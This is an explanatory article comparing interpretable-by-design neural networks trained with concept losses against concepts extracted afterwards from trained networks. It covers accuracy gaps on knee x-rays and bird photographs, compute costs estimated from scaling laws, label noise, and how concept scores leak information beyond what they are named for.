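# Interpretable by design or explained afterwards: training with concept losses compared with extracting concepts from a trained network

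## What are the two routes, and how is the cost of each measured?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to make models' workings understandable to people. It matters most for neural networks, the models behind modern image recognition and chatbots, because nobody writes the rules they follow. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training produces the rules as millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. Developers who want to understand such a model can build human-understandable concepts into its training, or they can train it for performance alone and look for concepts in it afterwards. The two camps disagree largely about how much accuracy the first approach loses and how far anyone can rely on the explanations from the second.

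### Networks, losses and concepts

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. In an image classifier, the first list holds pixel values and the last holds a score for each class. The lists in between are the activations, the network's intermediate results for one input.

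Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training examples. For classifiers and language models, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, averaged over many examples. For most language models, the right answer is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a real text. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows as the probability shrinks.

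That loss has no term for meaning. A network trained to tell bird species apart may or may not develop an activation that tracks red wings, and if it does, the same activation may track other things too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), which describes the company Guide Labs' language model Steerling-8B, defines a concept as a variable inside the model paired with a description in ordinary language of what the variable stands for. The variable must help produce the output, and a person must be able to change it. "Red wing" and "legal reasoning" both qualify if the model has a variable that matches the words. A domain expert, given enough context, must also be able to tell that the concept is present.

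### The two objectives, and a middle case

Single-stage training teaches a network its task and its concepts at the same time. The simplest way is to add a second term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

The concept loss penalises any mismatch between the model's concept variables and the concept labels in the training data, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of that penalty. Adding such a term is called concept regularisation.

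*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its standard form. The model consists of two functions. The first, g, turns a knee x-ray into a short list of concept scores, such as narrowing of the joint space or the presence of bone spurs. The second, f, uses only those scores to predict a grade for arthritis. The layer of scores is called the concept bottleneck. A radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can overwrite that score and see how the grade changes, which is called an intervention. To convert an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model, researchers only need to resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept and apply the concept loss there.

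When λ = 0, the objective is the same as an ordinary black box's. Raising λ puts more weight on matching the concept variables to their labels, which may reduce task accuracy. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for a set of bird photographs, in each case taking the model with the best task accuracy among those that still predicted the concepts well. The two values are weak evidence of which task was harder to reconcile with its concepts, because the x-rays had 10 concepts and the birds 112, and the losses were of different kinds.

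Two-stage training separates the two aims:

stage 1: choose the network's weights to minimise the task loss, then freeze them

stage 2: choose an extractor that best reads concepts from the frozen activations

In stage 2, the extractor is trained with its own loss, and the network stays fixed. If concept labels exist, the extractor can be a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from the activations. If they don't, it is often a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, breaks the label-free version into four steps. First, the user splits the trained model at some layer and runs a dataset through the first part to collect activations. The second step is to fit a concept model to those activations,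 so that each of its dimensions is a candidate concept. Third, the user gives each candidate a human-readable label, for instance by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The last step is to estimate how much each candidate contributes to the predictions.

Conversion lies between the two. It starts with a network already trained for performance, then alters or fine-tunes it (fine-tuning is a further, usually shorter, round of training) to make its computation interpretable. This is a form of two-stage training, but the second stage changes the weights, so conversion can damage accuracy in a way that a probe cannot. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), includes the example of B-cos language models, which are made by taking a pretrained model, swapping in transformations that encourage the weights to line up with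 the input, and fine-tuning the result.

The survey by Gao and colleagues instead counts a method as intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path of computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A converted network can meet this definition even though its first training ignored interpretability, so "interpretable by design" is a wider category than "trained on concepts from the start". Koh and colleagues' image models began from networks with general pretraining, but they still belong with single-stage training because no version learned the x-ray grades or bird species before learning the concepts.

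The word "sequential" can also cause confusion. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training a bottleneck, none of which trains a network for performance and then extracts concepts from it. Joint training minimises the combined loss above. Independent training trains f on the true concept labels and, separately, trains g to predict those labels from the input. Sequential training trains g first, on concept labels only, and then trains f on g's predictions, so it never produces a network that learned the task without concepts. Koh and colleagues treat it as the extreme of the joint objective where λ goes to infinity. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), the reason to train this way is that a concept predictor trained without regard to the final label is less likely to encode extra information about it, while f is still trained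 on the kind of imperfect predictions it will receive in use. Specialists mix these terms up as well. Gao and colleagues, for example, describe independent training as learning g and f "sequentially".

### The arguments for each route

The best-known case for building interpretability in is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), which calls it a "myth" that interpretability must reduce accuracy. Most of her evidence concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts that takes more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by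 at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the models to find faults in the data, then fixing them.

The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it looks. As Rudin points out, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. For images, where deep networks have a large advantage, she relies on prototype networks, which classify a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training pictures. She reports that they are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, but harder to train.

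Rudin's second argument is that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful. An explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it, so any explanation worth having separately must be wrong on some inputs. Even an explanation that matches most outputs can misrepresent how the model works. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A rule based on race could reproduce most of the model's predictions, and a judge who read that rule would wrongly think the model uses race. Rudin's argument concerns a second model that imitates the outputs of the first. It applies only partly to probes and sparse autoencoders, which use internal activations, but an extractor that simplifies those activations still leaves something out.

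Rudin also offers a reason why accurate interpretable models might be common. She calls the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best achievable on a dataset the Rashomon set. Finite data often fit many quite different models about equally well, so this set may be large. If it is large and varied enough, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. Rudin presents this as a suspicion rather than a theorem, and grants that such models may be hard to find. The search she proposes minimizes the fraction of training errors plus λ times the size of the model. With λ at 0.01, the search will give up one percentage point of training accuracy to make the model one term smaller. Her method can therefore trade accuracy for simplicity, but she denies that good solutions usually require giving up much accuracy.

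*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) lists a run of later architectures, Guide Labs' among them, that followed this call for models interpretable by construction.

The usual case for explaining afterwards starts with performance. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, intrinsically explainable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems. The article also cites the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* supports Rudin's position, but lists low effort and massive existing investment among the reasons people keep using black boxes. Rudin agrees that interpretable models take more effort, because constrained models are harder to optimise and need domain expertise. She adds that companies have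 a commercial motive to prefer black boxes, since they can charge for each prediction from a secret model but not for three rules that anyone can copy.

Two-stage training also lets researchers avoid deciding in advance which concepts matter, since a new question needs only a new extractor. But Koh and colleagues note that the network may never have learned the concept in question, in which case there is nothing to extract. *No silver bullet* criticizes the interpretable-by-design route, arguing that there is no rigorous definition of an interpretable model and that even the decision trees and rule lists usually called interpretable need explaining.

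Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) collected the views of specialists in reverse-engineering neural networks, from several AI companies, universities and non-profits, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write that training solely for performance and interpreting afterwards "may not be optimal" for anyone who wants a model that is both interpretable and capable. One reason is that sparse dictionaries must be trained for every layer studied, and each typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. A network that was easy to decompose would avoid this second round of training. They suggest forcing activations into discrete codes, using sparser activation functions or sparser weights, and fine-tuning for interpretability where training from scratch would be too expensive.

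This is a proposal for research. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that many earlier attempts to train for interpretable activations fell short on performance and allowed superposition to return. In superposition, a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the features overlap. The review predates the 2026 training runs that put concept losses into language models with billions of parameters.

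### Measuring the cost

The performance gap is the difference in performance between an interpretable model and an unconstrained one trained with the same data and the same compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. For classifiers, the natural unit is the percentage point of accuracy. Falls from 92% to 90% and from 99% to 97% are both two points, but the first raises the number of mistakes by a quarter and the second triples it.

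Accuracy is a coarse measure for language models because several next words are often reasonable. Researchers instead compare losses in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A gap of 0.03 nats means that the worse model gives the right token about 3% less probability, on a geometric average.

Whether 0.03 nats is a lot depends on what it would cost to win back, which is why the third measure is extra compute. It relies on scaling laws, the empirical finding that loss falls in a regular way as training grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

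loss = floor + A × compute^(−α)

The floor is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, A is a constant, and α measures how quickly loss falls as compute grows. In language modelling α is small, so even a large increase in compute reduces loss only modestly. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted a curve with no floor and found an α of about 0.054. Madsen and colleagues, also fitting without a floor, found 0.060 for their ordinary language models.

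If α = 0.06 and we ignore the floor, an interpretable model whose final loss is 1% higher than its unconstrained counterpart's needs k times the compute to catch up, where k^(−0.06) = 1/1.01. This gives k = 1.01^(1/0.06) ≈ 1.18, or about 18% more compute. A 5% gap requires about 2.3 times the compute, and a 10% gap nearly five times. An error of half a percent in measuring the loss changes the compute estimate by almost 9%.

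If loss has a floor below which it cannot fall, a constant percentage gap can take proportionally more compute to close as models scale up and improve. Madsen and colleagues' separate fit for the same ordinary models puts the floor at 1.857 nats. On a curve with that floor, chosen so that closing a 1% gap at a loss of 3.0 still takes 1.18 times the compute, closing a 1% gap at a loss of 2.2 takes about 1.5 times, because much less of the remaining loss can be removed.

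None of these units measures the labour of producing the concept labels needed before single-stage training with a concept loss can begin. They also omit the main drawback of extracting concepts afterwards, which is that the explanation may not be faithful to the network. A probe or sparse autoencoder sits beside the network, which in ordinary use still runs on its original activations, so the network's accuracy stays the same however much or little of those activations the extractor captures. Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it predicts, within a set tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the model, and if training prepared the model for that kind of intervention. A probe with perfect accuracy can still fail this test, because the network may not use the concept information that the probe finds in its activations.

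A strict concept bottleneck predicts from the concept scores alone, so if the concepts miss something the task needs, accuracy visibly drops. The shortfall in two-stage training doesn't show up in accuracy, so an accuracy table alone makes that method look better than it is.

One way to compare the two routes on the same scale is to run the network on its explanation, by replacing its real activations with the extractor's reconstruction of them. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test of this on OpenAI's GPT-4. With a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features inserted, the loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. If the exponent of 0.06 applied to GPT-4, the loss would be about 15% higher. The original GPT-4 performs as well as before, and the loss rises only when the network runs on the part of its activations that the autoencoder can reconstruct.

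## What does a classifier lose when it is trained on concepts from the start?

Koh and colleagues measured how much performance a classifier loses with a concept bottleneck, using knee x-rays and bird photographs. The bird photographs have since become the standard image benchmark for concept models.

### From picture to concepts to label

The x-ray task is to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 3, and the data cover 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients. ResNet-18, a standard image network, turns each x-ray into features. One layer converts these into ten concept scores for bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowed joint space at different places in the knee. A small three-layer network then turns the scores into a grade.

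The bird task has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Another standard network, Inception-v3, predicts 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a single linear layer predicts the species from them. That layer is easy to inspect because each attribute has one weight per species.

The three training schemes differ in how they handle mistakes by the concept predictor g. Independent training doesn't expose the label predictor f to these mistakes, while sequential training lets f learn to give less weight to concepts that g often gets wrong. Only joint training adjusts g to reduce errors in the predicted grade or species, so g can shift a concept score away from its label if that improves the prediction.

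The table gives the errors for each scheme, for a standard network trained without concept labels, and for a "multitask" network that has a concept loss but no bottleneck. X-ray errors are root mean square errors, in grades for the task and in standardised units for the concepts.

| Model | X-ray grade error | Wrong species | X-ray concept error | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
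| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 16.2% | not reported | not reported |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the x-rays. The sequential and joint models had about 5% less error than the standard network, and the independent model did about as well as the standard network, given how much its results varied between runs.

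The joint model's error rate in identifying bird species was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, which is about 14% more mistakes and well outside the variation between runs. The sequential model made 39% more mistakes than the standard network. Koh and colleagues call these results comparable too, which understates the differences.

The multitask network's results suggest that the bottleneck lowers accuracy by more than 2.4 points. This network was trained on the same concept labels as the joint model but could use any feature to choose a species, and it beat the joint model by 3.7 points on the birds. It also beat the standard network, so the concept labels helped, but forcing every prediction through the concepts more than cancelled the benefit.

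Knee grading probably suits a bottleneck better because radiologists use these same features to assign the grade. Some concept labels also followed from the grade. Radiologists assessed most features only in patients who reached a certain grade in at least one knee at some visit, and the dataset recorded zeros for everyone else.

The weight of the concept loss, λ, affects whether people can correct the model. For the x-ray models in general, replacing two predicted concepts with their true values cut the grade error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But when Koh and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01, putting in the true values made the grades slightly worse. The ten scores no longer measured the concepts they were named for, which is an example of the leakage discussed in the next section.

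Design choices that make a model more accurate after its concepts are corrected can also make it less accurate without correction. The independent x-ray model did slightly worse than the others without correction, but best when a simulated expert corrected all ten concepts. On the birds, the joint model passed raw, unbounded scores to its last layer. Replacing them with probabilities between 0 and 1 made corrections simpler and more effective, but raised the species error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

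### Reading the same concepts from a standard network

Koh and colleagues also tested whether a standard network learns these concepts anyway. They trained linear probes on its activations, and the probes predicted the concepts less accurately than the bottlenecks on both tasks, as the table shows. For the x-rays, they tried probes at several depths and kept the best. Probes on a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own concepts without labels, did no better, with an x-ray concept error of 0.676.

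The x-ray comparison is good evidence that a network trained only on grades doesn't keep all ten concepts in an easily readable form. The bird comparison is harder to interpret. Koh and colleagues had replaced the labels for individual photographs with one set per species, chosen by majority vote, so if most photographs of crows showed black wings, every crow counted as having them. The standard network named the right species in 82.5% of photographs, and for those, a lookup table from species to attributes would have got all 112 labels right. The network therefore held most of the attribute information, but the linear probe, trained on a single layer, failed to recover some of it.

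### Where concept labels improve accuracy

Concept labels help most when training examples are scarce. On the x-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard network trained on all of it. This is useful in medicine because getting a new x-ray requires another patient and another procedure, while a radiologist who is already reading an image can add a few concept scores with little extra work. The effect was small on the birds, where the joint model did slightly better than the standard network only when there were few photographs, and the other two schemes did worse than the standard network at every dataset size.

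Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from linear regression. Suppose an input has d dimensions, k concepts are noisy linear functions of it, and the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. Let σ_C² be the variance of the noise in the concepts and σ_Y² that of the noise in the label. As the number of training examples grows, the excess error (the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable) of an independent bottleneck and a standard model obeys:

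excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 100 input dimensions, 10 concepts, label noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the bound is about 0.18, so the bottleneck has less than a fifth of the excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the bound rises to 0.55. The bound is most favourable to the bottleneck when there are few concepts and they have little noise. The derivation assumes that the label depends on the input only through the concepts, so it doesn't cover cases where the list leaves out something that affects the label.

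Concepts can also protect a model from misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using one type of background for each species in training and a different type in testing. The standard network's error was 62.7%, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottlenecks. Several species share an attribute such as a black wing, so it appeared against several backgrounds and the background was a poor clue to it. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not give the same protection.

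### Constraints on part of the representation

Less strict designs tie only part of a network's computation to named concepts and leave the rest unconstrained. In *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021) put a concept module beside the classifier instead of in front of it. The classifier predicts from its full features, the module predicts from concepts, and an extra loss term penalises disagreement between the two predictions.

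With ResNet-18, this design reached 85.7% accuracy on AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes, against 81.6% for a concept bottleneck. On an earlier and smaller version of the bird dataset, it reached 65.3% against the bottleneck's 64.2%. Without concept labels, the same design scored 81.0% on the animals and 63.1% on the birds, which is further evidence that the labels help. But Sarkar and colleagues report no plain ResNet-18, so their results can't be used to measure the gap to a black box. The concepts also don't produce the final answer. On the birds, the concept module disagreed with the classifier on about 4% of pictures, and its own accuracy was 62.6%, below the bottleneck's.

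Concept whitening leaves the classifier in one piece and reorganises a layer inside it. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replaced a batch normalisation layer, a common component that rescales activations, with a module that computes:

output = Qᵀ W (Z − μ)

Z holds the layer's activations and μ their average. Multiplying by W "whitens" the activations, so that every axis has the same variance and no two axes are correlated. Whitened activations stay whitened under any rotation, so the training procedure can set the rotation Q to make pictures of the first concept score as high as possible on the first axis, pictures of the second concept on the second axis, and so on. It updates the network on its main task, and after every 20 batches it adjusts Q.

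The concept pictures can come from a different dataset. Chen and colleagues classified scenes from Places365, a collection of photographs of places, and took their concepts from cropped pictures of 80 kinds of object, such as people and beds, in another collection. Accuracy hardly moved:

| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
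| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

These networks had already learned the task when Chen and colleagues swapped in the module and trained for one more pass over the data. The figures therefore measure the effect of converting a trained network, although the module can also be included from the start. The extra pass may explain the small gains. Each run assigned only three concepts to axes, leaving most axes free to encode any information useful for classification.

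Chen and colleagues measured how similar a layer's activations were for pictures of different concepts, relative to pictures of the same concept. In a standard ResNet-18 this ratio averaged 0.94, so the layer barely separated the concepts. Whitening with seven concepts lowered it to 0.35, while an ordinary concept loss on the same layer lowered it only to 0.85. A concept loss can make each concept predictable without separating it from the others. Whitening has the opposite fault, because it forces every pair of axes to be uncorrelated even though concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" occur together.

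Sparse Concept Anchoring needs far fewer labels. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) choose a direction for a concept before training and pull the few labelled examples towards it. The network scales each internal representation to length 1, and the anchoring penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between a labelled example's representation and the chosen direction. A second penalty pushes examples apart. Training determines where all other concepts end up.

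The experiments used tiny autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. The inputs were single colours, each described by three numbers, and the anchored concept was red. On average, 83 of 96,064 training examples carried the label "red", or about 0.09%. That percentage makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the examples were repeated draws from a grid of only 512 colours.

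The anchored networks reconstructed all seven reported test colours with an error of 0.00. Removing the red direction raised the error for pure red to 0.28 and left the other six at 0.00. Permanently deleting the weights for that direction also ruined the reconstruction of cyan, red's opposite. Fraser and Wielopolski prevented this by adding penalties that kept other colours out of red's dimension.

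These results show control over a concept but don't measure how that control affects the network's performance. Fraser and Wielopolski report no comparison with a network trained without anchoring, and their task was unlikely to reveal a drop in performance because even the smallest network had enough internal dimensions to represent every colour. They also picked the best of 60 training runs for each result. They found no fixed penalty weights that worked, so they varied the weights during training using hand-tuned schedules. They propose extending the method to language but had not yet tried it.

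### Wrong and missing labels

A network trained on concepts inherits the mistakes in its concept labels. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by randomly flipping each yes-or-no label with a fixed probability. They followed Koh and colleagues' set-up with Inception-v3.

| Share of labels flipped | Bird species accuracy | Bird concept accuracy | AwA2 accuracy |
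|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 91.6% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 41.9% |

The bird model became almost useless while its average concept accuracy was still fairly high. Most of the accuracy loss was in about 23% of the concepts. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy on those concepts fell to about 40%, while accuracy on the rest stayed near 99%. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all among that 23%.

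This is partly because attributes are rare in the bird data, where only about 10% of labels are "present". Flipping 20% of 100 labels leaves 8 true "present" labels and creates 18 false ones. Flipping 40% leaves 6 true and creates 36 false, so the network learns what a rare attribute looks like from mostly wrong examples.

Correcting the concepts afterwards doesn't undo the harm from noisy labels. When Park and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy, but the one trained with 40% noise reached only 53.1%, because its final layer had also learned from bad labels. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly, raised accuracy to 54.2% at 20% noise, but added only one percentage point at 40%.

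Randomly flipping labels reduces accuracy more than many real labelling errors do. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the majority-vote labels for the birds with the original annotations of each photograph. The two agree on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs, partly because legs are often hidden and males and females of a species can look different. This disagreement is nearly as large as 20% random noise would produce, yet bottlenecks trained on the voted labels still name most species correctly. The voted labels are wrong in the same way for every photograph of a species, so a network can predict them by recognising the species. This preserves accuracy but weakens the link between a concept and what is visible in the photograph.

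Labels can also be missing because nobody thought of the concept or because the list of concepts can't capture it. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers only on the original annotations of each photograph, and the best one identified 37.5% of test birds. They don't treat this as an upper limit, because only one crowdworker annotated each picture and yes-or-no labels discard degrees of evidence. Still, concept models that score above 70% must be using information that these annotations don't contain.

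However, adding concepts can also make a classifier worse. The x-ray data originally had 18 concepts besides the grade. Koh and colleagues dropped eight that were absent in at least 95% of cases, because the network couldn't learn them and including them made its predicted grades less accurate.

### Comparisons on equal backbones

The choice of backbone, the large image network that supplies the features, can affect accuracy as much as the bottleneck does. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 70.8% accuracy on the birds for a concept model with an Inception backbone and 68.3% for the same model with ResNet-18. That 2.5-point difference is about as large as the 2.4-point difference between Koh and colleagues' joint and standard models.

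Accuracy also depends on training details. With Inception-v3 backbones, published accuracies for concept bottlenecks on the birds include 74.3% from Park and colleagues, 76.5% from *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* and 80.1% from Koh and colleagues' joint model. Sharpness-aware minimisation alone raised Park and colleagues' figure for clean labels to 79.0%. Comparing a concept model from one laboratory with a black box from another therefore shows almost nothing about how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is trained on concepts.

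In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) compare concept models with a plain linear classifier that uses the same pretrained image encoder. They say that adding the bottleneck often reduces accuracy. To reduce this loss, they train the concept model partly to imitate the plain classifier's outputs.

They also show that the gap can vanish even when the concepts are meaningless. Many recent concept models use one linear step from features to concepts and another from concepts to classes. Together these amount to a single linear step, so the model can behave like the plain classifier whatever its concepts are called. On ImageNet100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes, linear concept models scored above 85% with random strings of letters as concepts. Tapli and colleagues fix this by putting a nonlinear function before the concept layer, which makes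 accuracy depend on the choice of concepts.

*AnyBottle* (2026) reports concept models that match their black-box teachers on six image datasets, without manual concept labels. It takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, so it is a method that extracts concepts after training.

Koh and colleagues compared the bottlenecks and the standard networks fairly, starting both from the same backbones. But those backbones had been pretrained without a concept loss on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and for the x-rays the researchers then retrained only the last 12 convolutional layers. The experiments therefore measure how much performance drops when a concept loss is added during fine-tuning. The drop could be larger or smaller for a network that starts from random weights. Both tasks also had a short, fixed list of answers, and radiologists or birdwatchers already used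 the concepts to reach them. The gaps of zero on knees and 2.4 points on birds are weak evidence about tasks where no expert could write out the concepts in advance.

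## When a concept model matches a black box, are the concepts doing the work?

A concept model can match a black box because its concepts capture what the task requires, or because its concept scores carry useful information beyond the concepts they are named for. Researchers call this extra information "leakage" when the model uses it for its task. The model's accuracy may be the same in either case.

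*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts covers this. Training may then encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects that score also overwrites the hidden signal, so the recommendation can change for reasons unrelated to grade.

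### How extra information gets through the bottleneck

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated leakage on data simple enough to plot. Each point had two numerical features and belonged to exactly one of three concepts, with 300 points per concept. The task was to predict a yes-or-no label, which was "yes" for about 60% of the points. The boundary between the two labels cut across the concepts.

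A small network that received only the true concepts had three possible inputs, so it could learn at most one answer for each concept. It got 74.5% of the labels right.

Mahinpei and colleagues then trained a sequential bottleneck. Its first network predicted the concepts from the two features and predicted the correct one for 87.0% of the points. Its second network predicted the label from the three concept scores with 95.9% accuracy, even though the scores were an imperfect copy of concepts that support only 74.5%. A network trained directly on the features, without concepts, reached 99.3%.

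The scores could carry the extra information because they were continuous. A point deep inside a concept's region got a different score from a point near the edge, though both had the same concept label. Exactly one concept applied to each point, so the three scores amounted to two independent numbers, as many as there were original features. When Mahinpei and colleagues plotted the scores, the original data was only slightly distorted and the task boundary was mostly intact. The second network could therefore learn nearly the same boundary as a network without concepts.

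A results table would show this bottleneck as only 3.4 percentage points less accurate than the black box. But the concepts alone support 74.5% accuracy, and the other 21.4 percentage points come from where each data point lies within its concept's region. The bottleneck's accuracy also depends on engineering choices. When Mahinpei and colleagues squeezed the scores into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%, although the concepts and the task were the same.

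Concepts unrelated to the task can also leak information. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then used "is a four" and "is a five" as the only concepts for telling odd digits from even ones. Both concepts were false for every image, so a model given their true values could only guess and would be right half the time. The bottleneck reached 69% accuracy because an image's score for "is a four" reflects how much it looks like a four, which differs between, say, a nine and a zero.

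They also tried meaningless concepts, made by randomly splitting the space of possible images in two. With 100 such concepts, a model that used soft (continuous) scores told odd from even with 92.4% accuracy. With the true yes-or-no values, it still reached 78.3%. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this result: if a linear classifier can separate the classes using an image's internal representation, it can probably also do so using random concepts, once their number is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions in the representation. This also fits the high scores that Tapli and colleagues got with random strings of letters.

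### What joint training adds

The bottlenecks in these experiments were sequential, so the concept predictor was not trained on the task. Joint training does train it on the task, which rewards it for encoding the answer. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) measured this effect by training bottlenecks with a single concept each on Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays. They compared these with an "oracle", a model that predicts the arthritis grade from the concept's true value. A bottleneck that uses only the concept should not do much better than the oracle.

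| Model | Grade error with one concept | Grade error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model beat the oracle by a wide margin for all ten concepts. With the best single concept, its error was about the same as the 0.441 of Koh and colleagues' standard network. The sequential and independent models stayed close to the oracle. The sequential model did slightly better than the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, which fits Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that some leakage occurs even without joint training.

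The full bottleneck looks better in the last column. The true values of all ten concepts nearly determine the grade, so hidden information would help the full model much less, and most of its remaining error must come from mispredicting the concepts. Leakage is a bigger problem when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label was "yes" if at least two were true. Knowing only two of the concepts allows at most 75% accuracy, because the third determines the label when those two disagree. A joint bottleneck trained on two of the concepts got more than 90% right when the concept loss had a low weight.

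Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. For the bird model's wing-pattern concept, the maps highlighted the whole bird in both independent and joint models. This is weaker evidence than the oracle comparison. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect existing saliency methods may not suit bottlenecks, and *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) reports maps from a related model that did match the concepts' names.

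### What the remedies cost

The strictest remedy is a hard bottleneck, which rounds each concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label predictor. Parisini and colleagues combine this with independent training, so the label predictor cannot learn a hidden code. Their leakage scores for such models were close to zero on every dataset.

How much accuracy a model loses when leakage is prevented depends on how complete its concepts are. For the bird photographs, Parisini and colleagues found that a classifier given the true values of all 112 attributes named every species correctly. After they removed a large share of the attributes, its accuracy fell to 83.6%, and a real model would also make mistakes in predicting the attributes. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) kept only 22 bird concepts. An independently trained bottleneck then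 reached 47.6% accuracy, while a model with 500 extra unlabelled neurons beside the concepts reached 73.3%. In this case, preventing leakage would lower accuracy by about 26 points.

Concept embedding models try to avoid this cost by giving each concept more room. The network produces two lists of numbers for each concept, one to represent it as present and one as absent. It also predicts the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on a blend:

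concept representation = p × "present" list + (1 − p) × "absent" list

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero, 2022) reports that these models match or beat standard networks, and that correcting their concepts raises accuracy more than it does in ordinary bottlenecks. But the concept loss applies only to p, so the lists can contain other information that helps with the task. Parisini and colleagues report that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts leaves a concept embedding model's accuracy essentially unchanged, which would be very surprising if its predictions depended mainly on the named concepts.

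Other designs keep the named concepts as single scores and represent the missing information separately. Sawada and Nakamura added 144 unlabelled concepts to the 112 bird attributes, which cut the species error from 19.9% to 17.7%. Koh and colleagues' standard network had an error of 17.5%, so the extra concepts closed nearly all of the gap between the concept model and the standard network. Adding only 16 cut the error to 18.3%. The model multiplies each concept by a weight and adds up the results, but it computes new weights for every image, so information can also bypass the named concepts through the weights.

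Adding free slots also doesn't reliably keep extra information out of the named concepts. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a free slot to their two-concept model, it did not consistently learn the missing third concept, and the named slots still leaked.

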